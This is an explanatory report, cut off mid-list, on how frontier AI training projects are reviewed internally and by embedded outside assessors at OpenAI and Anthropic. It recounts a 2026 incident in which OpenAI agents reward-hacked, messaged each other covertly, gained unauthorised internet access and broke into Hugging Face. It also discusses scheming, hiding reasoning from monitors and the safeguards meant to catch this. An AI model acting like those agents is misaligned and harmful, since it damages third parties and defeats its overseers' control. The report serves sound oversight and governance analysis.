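# Independent technical review of frontier AI training projects: how review units are designed and whether they improve decisions

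## What is independent technical review of a training project?

In an independent technical review of an AI training project, people outside the team building the model assess the project's technical evidence and recommend whether to start, continue, change or stop the work. This report covers frontier projects, which produce the most capable AI models of their day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A frontier training project runs from the plan and the compute budget (the amount of computation the developer plans to use) to the first use of the model inside the company.

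Space agencies, nuclear regulators and banks have relied on comparable reviews for decades. AI developers started later, and at first they mostly let outsiders test a nearly finished model in the days or weeks before its release. Reviewing the training itself is harder because the model keeps changing and developers make several separate decisions during training.

### The stages of a project and the decisions in them

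At the start of a training project, planners decide how much computation to set aside, what data to use and how large the model should be, and they forecast from smaller models what the new one will be able to do. The new model doesn't exist yet, so a reviewer can examine only the forecast, the record of earlier models and the protections the company intends to have ready. The decision at this stage is whether to commit the chips and money, and on what conditions.

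In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. A company can delay this stage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, reports that Anthropic decided to delay pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. Once pretraining is under way, a reviewer can measure the model's performance. OpenAI's leaders have proposed setting common capability limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. According to the same article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hardly comparable between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

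A reinforcement learning run usually comes next. The model writes programs or operates a computer, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. This stage makes the model useful as an agent that can carry out long tasks by itself with software tools. The model can also learn to cheat, since a trick that fools the grader scores as well as an honest solution (researchers call this reward hacking). The decisions open to review include which tasks to set, how to score them, what network access to allow, and whether to continue a run that shows bad signs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest frontier reinforcement learning run and had not said when it would resume. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier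 AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run.

Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training. A team can return to an earlier checkpoint when something goes wrong, and a reviewer can use the series to trace how the model changed. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, lists what an outsider could examine: the checkpoints, the data and tasks used in training, and a log of what the developer noticed during the run and did about it.

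The log matters more than it may seem to. If a model starts cheating so heavily that its progress suffers, the team can repair the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began, or add training examples of better behaviour to overwrite the bad. Either response is reasonable once, but Apollo Research argues that many repeated responses amount to a training process of their own, which risks selecting a model whose faults are no longer visible. This is most worrying when the team sees alarming passages in the model's written reasoning and responds by training on nicer-looking reasoning.

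Employees usually use a model before customers do, and this internal use brings it into contact with real code and real systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. Releasing a model also requires deciding who gets access and with which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had already found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has proposed tying tests to events, such as a model overtaking the previous best while still in training.

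### Who recommends and who decides

The project team builds the model and wants it to succeed. A review unit outside that team assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation to a decision-maker, who has the authority to start, continue, change or stop the project. The review unit can still belong to the same company as the project team. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

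Keeping the recommendation separate from the decision helps later readers tell a poor assessment from a poor decision. This requires a written record of both, along with any dissent, meaning a reasoned disagreement by someone who took part in the assessment. A review unit may judge a risk correctly, and the decision-maker may still go ahead for reasons outside the unit's competence, such as a competitor's position.

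Units differ most in what happens when they object. A unit with the power to advise gives its opinion, and the decision-maker may proceed the same day. A unit that holds a gate controls a point that the project may not pass until a stated review is complete. It can insist on missing evidence and take the time it needs, but once it has finished, the project may continue even if the finding is unfavourable. A unit with a veto can stop the project unless a higher authority overturns its refusal, which makes the unit a decision-maker on that one question. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises, since leadership can reject its recommendations, whereas the reviews between OpenAI's three stages work at least as gates. Titles are a poor guide to these powers, since a "safety board" may have any of them or none.

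### Evaluation, audit, regulation and investigation

Four neighbouring activities overlap with review, and the same organisations often carry them out. One is model evaluation, in which an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks and reports how many it solves, or how often it complies with a harmful request. A reviewer uses these results but must also ask whether the tasks were the right ones, whether the tested checkpoint resembles the model that will be running next week, and whether the protections would hold if the score were wrong.

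An auditor typically compares a company's practice with a standard, for people who must rely on the company but can't see inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a full auditing regime, therefore lists safer outcomes for users and more confident investment among the expected gains. A review unit instead writes mainly to advise the decision-maker on what to do next.

Regulators have the force of law, which a review unit normally lacks. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Incident investigators start after the harm is done and work back to its causes. METR and Redwood Research did this for OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, within a seven-day window set by OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes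 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Unlike a reviewer in the middle of a run, an investigator knows which of many odd signals mattered.

### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The usual terms for the different ways outsiders can contribute to a review come from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. It sorts outside assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

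Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. An assessor may re-run the developer's tests, which is most useful where a result is surprising or falls just short of a danger threshold. This is expensive and requires a nearly identical version of the model. Alternatively, the assessor may study the design of the tests, such as whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. This can be done early, while the developer can still change the tests, but it will not reveal mistakes made in running them. The broadest form, which the Frontier Model Forum calls holistic review, examines all the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion that the company may proceed.

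In a robustness assessment, outside reviewers use their own methods to test whether the developer's conclusion holds. They may design new tests or attack the model's safeguards as a hostile user would. Supplementation is closer to consultancy. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer lacks the knowledge to design. The specialist may greatly improve the evidence without judging the developer's claims, so supplementation alone does not provide an independent check.

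The agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026, as ITPro describes them, fit this scheme fairly well. The research firm Transluce will provide confirmation by looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Apollo Research's work is closer to robustness. It will judge whether selected models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire, another research firm, will help analyse models during training. This seems to be supplementation because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

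Holistic review often examines a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes their history in safety-critical industries. For a training run, the argument might start from the claim that the agents cannot reach the internet. The evidence might be a series of failed attempts to break out. The argument would also state its assumptions, such as the absence of unknown flaws in the software around the agents, and its conditions, such as nobody changing the configuration. A reviewer tests the links between these parts. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults to look for, including taking an absence of evidence for evidence of absence, picking favourable data, arguing in a circle, and assuming that an adversary will not try something simple.

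The Forum acknowledges a weakness in this method, which is that documents describe how a system's designers meant it to work, and it may not run that way. The classification as a whole also warrants some caution, because the Forum's members are the companies being assessed. They are describing their current practice, in which the developer chooses when outsiders come in and how deeply they look.

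### Why review at release comes too late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), it was measuring its models' hacking ability and had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they reached the internet, searched for the answers to their test, and obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

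The trouble had begun in training, according to the account OpenAI gave a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, which it was not supposed to contact. On 26 May an agent gained internet access that nobody had granted. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff repaired the affected system, but the leaders of the response did not understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion on 20 July, and disclosed its involvement the next day.

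The chances to intervene were at the approval of the reinforcement learning runs, at the checkpoints, and at the decision to resume testing in July. A review at release would have caught none of these problems, because no release was coming. A gate between research and internal use would not have helped, because the agents did the damage during the research stage.

It is much less certain that a review unit would have taken those chances. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more frequent over a training run that contributed to the model. But it found this using monitoring tools that it had improved with hindsight. A reviewer working from documents would have found them reassuring, since even on 21 July OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated". The design of the test offered a clearer clue. No OpenAI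 model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. A reviewer could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand from past results, and asked what very persistent agents would do when they could not succeed.

Another argument for early review does not depend on this incident. Apollo Research is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too opaque for developers to predict what it would do in other circumstances. A model may have both properties by the end of training, so testing an intermediate checkpoint could reveal scheming that the final model would hide. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and it has an interest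 in the matter because it intends to carry out such assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, considers open-ended testing most valuable on models that are deployed or about to be, because findings from earlier versions may be artefacts of development. That seems right for misuse by customers, but it does not help with harm that a model can do inside the company. OpenAI already accepts this for the gravest cases. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the level it labels Critical, whatever the company's plans for release.

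Earlier review would still have faced the problem that arose in May, when OpenAI staff had seen the behaviour but the company did not change what it was doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from the company's technical report, that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and had failed to act on them. The evidence on review units therefore needs to show both whether reviewers find what the project team missed and whether anyone acts on what they find.

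## How do AI companies review their own training projects?

AI companies set limits on dangerous models before they had settled who would check their compliance. In an early edition of its comparison of company policies, METR found that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment, but the companies had only expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

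OpenAI has since described its internal reviews in enough detail to follow a project from training to release. It set out the rules in several documents, written at different times and for different purposes, and they don't always give the final decision to the same people. Suppose OpenAI wants to use reinforcement learning to train a new model to work as an agent, let its employees use it, and then sell access to it. Suppose also that earlier tests have shown the model is capable at hacking.

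### Approving the training run

The first hurdle, which is also the newest, is the safety documentation for reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI called for in its guidelines of 28 September 2026. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration. It doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

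According to 卜's article on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the requirement applies to both starting and continuing a run, and the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

The team has to show how its alignment training avoids rewarding bad behaviour. AI agents and human reviewers search the training data for tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and staff adjust the graders so that cheating isn't rewarded. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds two safeguards. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it from monitors. Developers should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this awareness blocks further progress.

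Containment means keeping agents inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they work. OpenAI wants its staff to attack these environments repeatedly with checkpoints from the training run, and to store the agents' records where nobody can alter them. It also wants a monitoring system that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour and alerts a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

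The automatic pause would have helped with part of the problem before the Hugging Face break-in, because it stops a run when nobody acts. It would have helped less in early July, when OpenAI's staff responded to an outage but misunderstood its cause, because someone who acknowledges an alert but misreads it can still let the run continue.

Once the training team at OpenAI has made its case, an employee from another team writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply to it. The report is described as a deliberate search for holes in the argument, together with a separate estimate of the risk. Because the report is assigned, it will exist even when nobody objects to the run. This makes criticism routine and easier for the critic, but it also means a reader can't infer from a dissent report that anyone at OpenAI opposed the run.

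The case then goes to the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Any one of the three can veto the run, which makes this stricter than a majority vote.

The protection the vetoes add depends on whether the three executives would make different mistakes. If each had an even chance of stopping a dangerous run, and each judged independently, at least one would stop it about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). If all three relied on the same flawed test results and felt the same pressure to finish the model, the figure could fall towards 50%. The dissent report is therefore important, because it is the only document they see that the training team did not write.

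In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wants to extend the veto to the board and members of the technical staff, so that it isn't confined to one level of management. OpenAI's reporting lines give some support to this idea. A reorganisation in mid-2026 put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, who reported to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to aidatumpoint's newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. If that arrangement still holds, the executive who casts the veto for safety reports to the executive in charge of research.

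OpenAI responds to such conflicts of interest by holding leaders personally accountable. The senior leader in charge of a training run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews. This may well make leaders more careful, but it also gives them a reason to prefer a reassuring safety case to a candid one.

Approval can also lapse. If staff discover something that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. This requirement may matter more than the original approval because the model keeps changing during training.

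OpenAI was still introducing these practices internally when it published them, and it expected to revise them within weeks. They describe how the company intends to make decisions, but checking whether it follows them will require a record of actual runs. The blogger thezvi thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of its earlier practice, but doubts it would provide an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Reviewers would learn more under this rule, because a blocked attempt shows what the model would do if the safeguard were weaker.

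### Letting employees use the model

The September guidelines stop at the end of reinforcement learning. The Indian Express notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment, so a different review is needed to decide whether our example model may leave the research environment.

OpenAI explained in November 2026 that during research it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave well, and that it trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use the model for practical work, they give it broader access, so safety depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the systems around it. The reviewers have to judge whether the protections together suit the model's capabilities and its new access, since a reassuring test result from the sandbox may not be enough outside it.

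The company is less definite about who these reviewers are, saying only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A project could apparently move from research to internal use without the advisory group reviewing it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is firmer about models that reach its High level for cybersecurity. It requires safeguards against misalignment (the model doing severe harm on its own initiative) before the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

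The Framework sketches how staff could argue that these safeguards suffice. They identify every plausible known route to severe harm and cover each route with at least one of five claims:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It applies human values consistently, even in unfamiliar situations.
- It follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out the harm.
- Human and AI overseers would detect harmful actions and prevent them.
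- The surrounding system gives the model no means of carrying out the harm.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To test the overseers, staff can train a hostile agent, or play the part of one, and measure how much of its behaviour the monitors catch. To test the surrounding system, they can ask the model to break through a simplified, weaker version of the security controls. If it fails, that is some evidence that the real controls will hold.

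The argument's weak point is that it covers only known routes, so it does not protect against one that nobody has thought of, however thorough staff are with their list. thezvi has a similar worry about the September guidelines, which ask for a complete account of the remaining risks but seem to approach it by listing them. A useful reviewer would therefore spend some time looking for missing routes as well as checking the evidence for those already listed.

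The Framework applies to some agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the state of the art. It covers models still in development only if forecasts suggest that they could pose a severe risk at that stage, in which case OpenAI selects a suitable checkpoint and assesses it. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but only if someone notices them and brings them to the group.

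### Releasing the model

The Preparedness Framework sets out a fuller procedure for releases. Staff first run automated tests to estimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. They test the model at its highest settings, with the best available supporting software, and also test a version that rarely refuses requests. They compile the results, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group.

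The group can conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a closer investigation, which may involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The group can also ask an independent expert for an opinion on the evidence, but it doesn't have to.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes each way severe harm could occur, the protections against it, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group may recommend release, request further tests of the protections, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

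The group must also consider dangerous models that other companies have released. If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm when criminals can use another company's model. But the provision makes a technical assessment of one model depend partly on competitors' behaviour, and the group's members are company leaders, who may find it hard to consider that behaviour separately from OpenAI's commercial interests.

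All the group's recommendations go to the chief executive, or to someone the chief executive designates, who decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk.

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It requires a written justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this justification. The new rulebook also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm. It covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

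The legal rulebook refers readers to the decision-making appendix of the Preparedness Framework instead of creating a new decision-maker for releases. OpenAI (2026) described the framework at the time as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The rulebook does add an overseer, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which supervises these risks for the purposes of European law.

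Companies borrow from each other in designing these procedures. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports resemble a practice of Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which dangers to track. But companies with similar documents may distribute authority differently, so readers can't infer from OpenAI's rules who makes the final decision at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

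### Which reviews can stop a project

The documents give people at OpenAI very different powers over our example project.

| Person or body | Role | Power to stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the dissent report | Criticises the safety case for a training run | None, but the training team must reply |
| Head or vice-president of research, head of safety, chief scientist | Review the safety case for a training run | Each has a veto |
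| Staff who carry out the review between stages | Assess the model and its protections | The model can't advance until they have finished |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards and whether to release | None |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the final decision on release | Full |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and demands information | None stated for the committee itself |
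| Board of directors | Supervises the company's leadership | Can reverse a decision or order a different course |

The Safety Advisory Group has less power than its place in the procedure suggests. OpenAI specifies in the decision-making appendix that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive may therefore act before receiving any advice from the group.

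The company's power to proceed without the advisory group is not limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer. There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because an advisory body that can delay a decision indefinitely has a veto in practice, and a company may need to act within hours, for instance to withdraw a dangerous model. However, the appendix already lets the group process reports of urgent risks on a fast track.

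The group also depends on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew, so a chief executive who finds a member too cautious can let that member's term expire. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so the group's recommendations do not have to reflect the majority view.

The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can see the process and ask for reports, but the appendix does not require either of them to approve a release in advance. Reversal works reasonably well for a product that the company can withdraw, but it is of little use for a training run in which the agents have already escaped, unless the committee hears about the risk beforehand. The September guidelines help here by opening safety cases to internal oversight bodies such as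 the committee, and by giving auditors enough access to verify them.

OpenAI also has rules that should apply whatever reviewers recommend. The strictest rules are for models that reach the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive ultimately decides when the rule applies and when the company has satisfied it.

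In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. By August 2026 eWeek was reporting that its models had reached that threshold in cybersecurity, yet version 2 still appears to be the latest published text. OpenAI may have written the missing standards internally. If so, outsiders can't check whether the conditions for resuming development were demanding or whether OpenAI wrote them to fit the safeguards it already had.

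The vetoes of September 2026 improve considerably on this arrangement because they give named office-holders the power to stop a run before it does harm. The Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive the final decision on releases, while the guidelines give three executives a veto over training, and it is less clear how the two sets of rules fit together. If the chief executive could overrule a veto on a training run, or replace the person who cast it, the veto would be closer to strong advice.

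### Who does the assessing

Reviewers need good technical evidence, and OpenAI has changed who produces it. In 2023 the company set up its Preparedness team to track and reduce catastrophic risks. Under OpenAI's trial framework that year, the team did the technical work and reported to the new Safety Advisory Group. The group could then regularly get evidence from a team whose job was to assess dangers rather than to finish a particular model.

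OpenAI dissolved the team in the summer of 2026, according to Goryachev, a blogger relaying a Financial Times report of 17 August. Senior staff in several other groups took over its work in a restructuring before the company's planned stock market listing. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February.

The reorganisation did not abolish the review procedure. The Preparedness Framework does not name the team as the author of the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report, so other employees can write them without breaching it. The advisory group also survived, since OpenAI was still referring to it in November. In May, the company's legal rulebook still listed a head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to the rulebook, which suggests that the reorganisation was not planned far in advance or was poorly coordinated with the work on the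 rulebook.

Dispersing the work could have advantages. Specialists who sit close to a training project may see problems earlier than a separate team that receives a model near the end, and the September guidelines call for much more evidence from the training team itself. But the people who assess a model may come to share the deadlines and loyalties of the people who build it. A standing team also accumulates experience across projects, so it can recognize a reassuring argument that failed before. Whether OpenAI has preserved that experience depends on which groups the specialists joined and who now assigns their work. The reported account includes only a general description of where they went.

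### What outsiders cannot see

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to keeping an internal record of the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive.

The public receives less information. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluation results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model. For models above the High threshold, it also promises information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. The Framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing the names of the advisory group's members, how they split on a question or what they recommended. It also does not require the chief executive to disclose when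 he rejects a recommendation.

These omissions make it impossible to calculate the group's heed rate, the share of its warnings on which the decision-maker acts. A company that always followed its reviewers and one that always overruled them could release equally detailed safety reports. The published reasons for a release come from the people whose view prevailed, and they may be accurate but still leave out the best objection to the release.

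Training decisions are even harder to follow. The Framework ties its public disclosures to releases, so the company need not publish one for a model it never releases, even if that model is its most dangerous. The September guidelines partly fill this gap by requiring OpenAI to publish its findings after investigating a severe misalignment incident. 卜 reports that the company must also notify affected third parties as soon as possible, and that its own employees can apply for the original records of what the model did. If executives approved a run despite a strong dissent report and the run happened to go well, there would be no public record of it.

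Outside assessors may begin to see more of this material. OpenAI's first embedded assessments are meant to complement its safety cases, according to a company statement in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems.

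## What access and freedom do outside reviewers have?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside reviewers work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his offer on 12 September. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, he presented it as the first step of a plan to slow the advance of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged that his company would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access".

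These outside reviewers are embedded assessors, who work inside a company and have access to some of its internal systems, documents or staff. Earlier reviewers mostly worked with what the company sent them. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company had let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models but had to approve any non-public information it disclosed.

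A reviewer needs enough access to have something to tell the public, and the freedom to publish it. A reviewer who can't publish anything is in effect a consultant to the company, even with full access. The September promises covered both access and freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

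### The dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, which is more control than those phrases suggest. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

The companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The Indian Express lists two precautions under discussion. Company employees might watch the assessors work, and an assessor embedded at one laboratory might have to agree not to work at another at the same time. Both would reduce leaks, but employees would probably speak less freely in front of a colleague sent to observe. The second precaution would also limit each assessor to one laboratory at a time, and few people are qualified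 to do this work for even one company.

A contract exception for trade secrets is difficult to write because trade secrets can also be evidence of risk. For example, a competitor would like to copy the scoring rules for a reinforcement learning run, but a reviewer needs them to judge whether the run rewarded cheating.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, while Anthropic would comment on and approve reports from new firms until it had established a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

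OpenAI's reply doesn't rule out considerable control over what reviewers publish. If a company can decide which parts of a report are confidential, it doesn't need to approve the whole report. Reuters saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

A company's edits to a review can also go beyond removing confidential information. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian article relaying Reuters. The researchers said their main conclusions survived, but tone and emphasis influence which findings readers take seriously. A rule allowing the company to remove only confidential facts would have prevented some of those changes.

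More than 200 academics and researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for assessors against retaliation by the companies. РБК-Україна links their concern to the lack of legal rules, since even the White House Accord the companies signed in September lacked clear instructions for carrying out the assessments.

### Anthropic's three tiers

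Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

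The exception for architecture could matter for safety because a model's design may affect how much of its reasoning appears as text that monitors can read. Anthropic worries that assessors may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval, so METR's access to this evidence depends on Anthropic's judgement.

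METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. It therefore can't add a category after reading an unwelcome finding, although it could still stretch an existing one. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

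In return, METR's team has accepted binding agreements and works apart from the rest of the organisation. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This separation is less restrictive than banning the whole organisation from working elsewhere, and it lets METR assess OpenAI during the same months. But it leaves the team's six members with fewer colleagues to check difficult judgements with.

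Anthropic's other outside reviewers have less freedom. Evaluators at the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is the only organisation at the top tier, which adds employee-level access.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's periodic published assessment of its models' risks. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after this one. Prior approval is easier to justify here than elsewhere, since a detailed account of how a model helps with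 a pathogen could help an attacker. But a right to approve the whole review also covers criticism that wouldn't help an attacker.

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before settling what Faculty could access or how it would report. The planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing (attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses) and assessments of whether models behave as intended. In October Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

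Funding for these arrangements differs, as far as it is public. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model), according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It can afford this because it has other funders, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to a METR announcement. Press reports on the Faculty arrangement do not identify who pays for it. Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success because of a multi-year partnership, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients.

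That interest is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria. The company wants evaluators of frontier models to have the expertise to notice when a test fails (for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned), financial and operational independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. METR comes reasonably close to meeting all four criteria. SecureBio doesn't yet have freedom to publish, and Accenture's partnership makes Faculty's independence doubtful, even if Faculty's engineers do excellent work.

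Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic chose METR and could presumably decline to invite it again, while a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are far too few to audit a frontier laboratory.

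### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic gives METR general access and lists the exceptions, while OpenAI chooses a question with each assessor and gives the access needed to answer it. That access may include checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, according to a list from OpenAI quoted by ITPro. Access limited to a chosen question is easier to secure, but the assessor is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

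METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and records from the systems that monitor for misalignment. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi, the two have also provisionally agreed that METR will assess the monitoring systems themselves.

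Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI studying subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers. They will test four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
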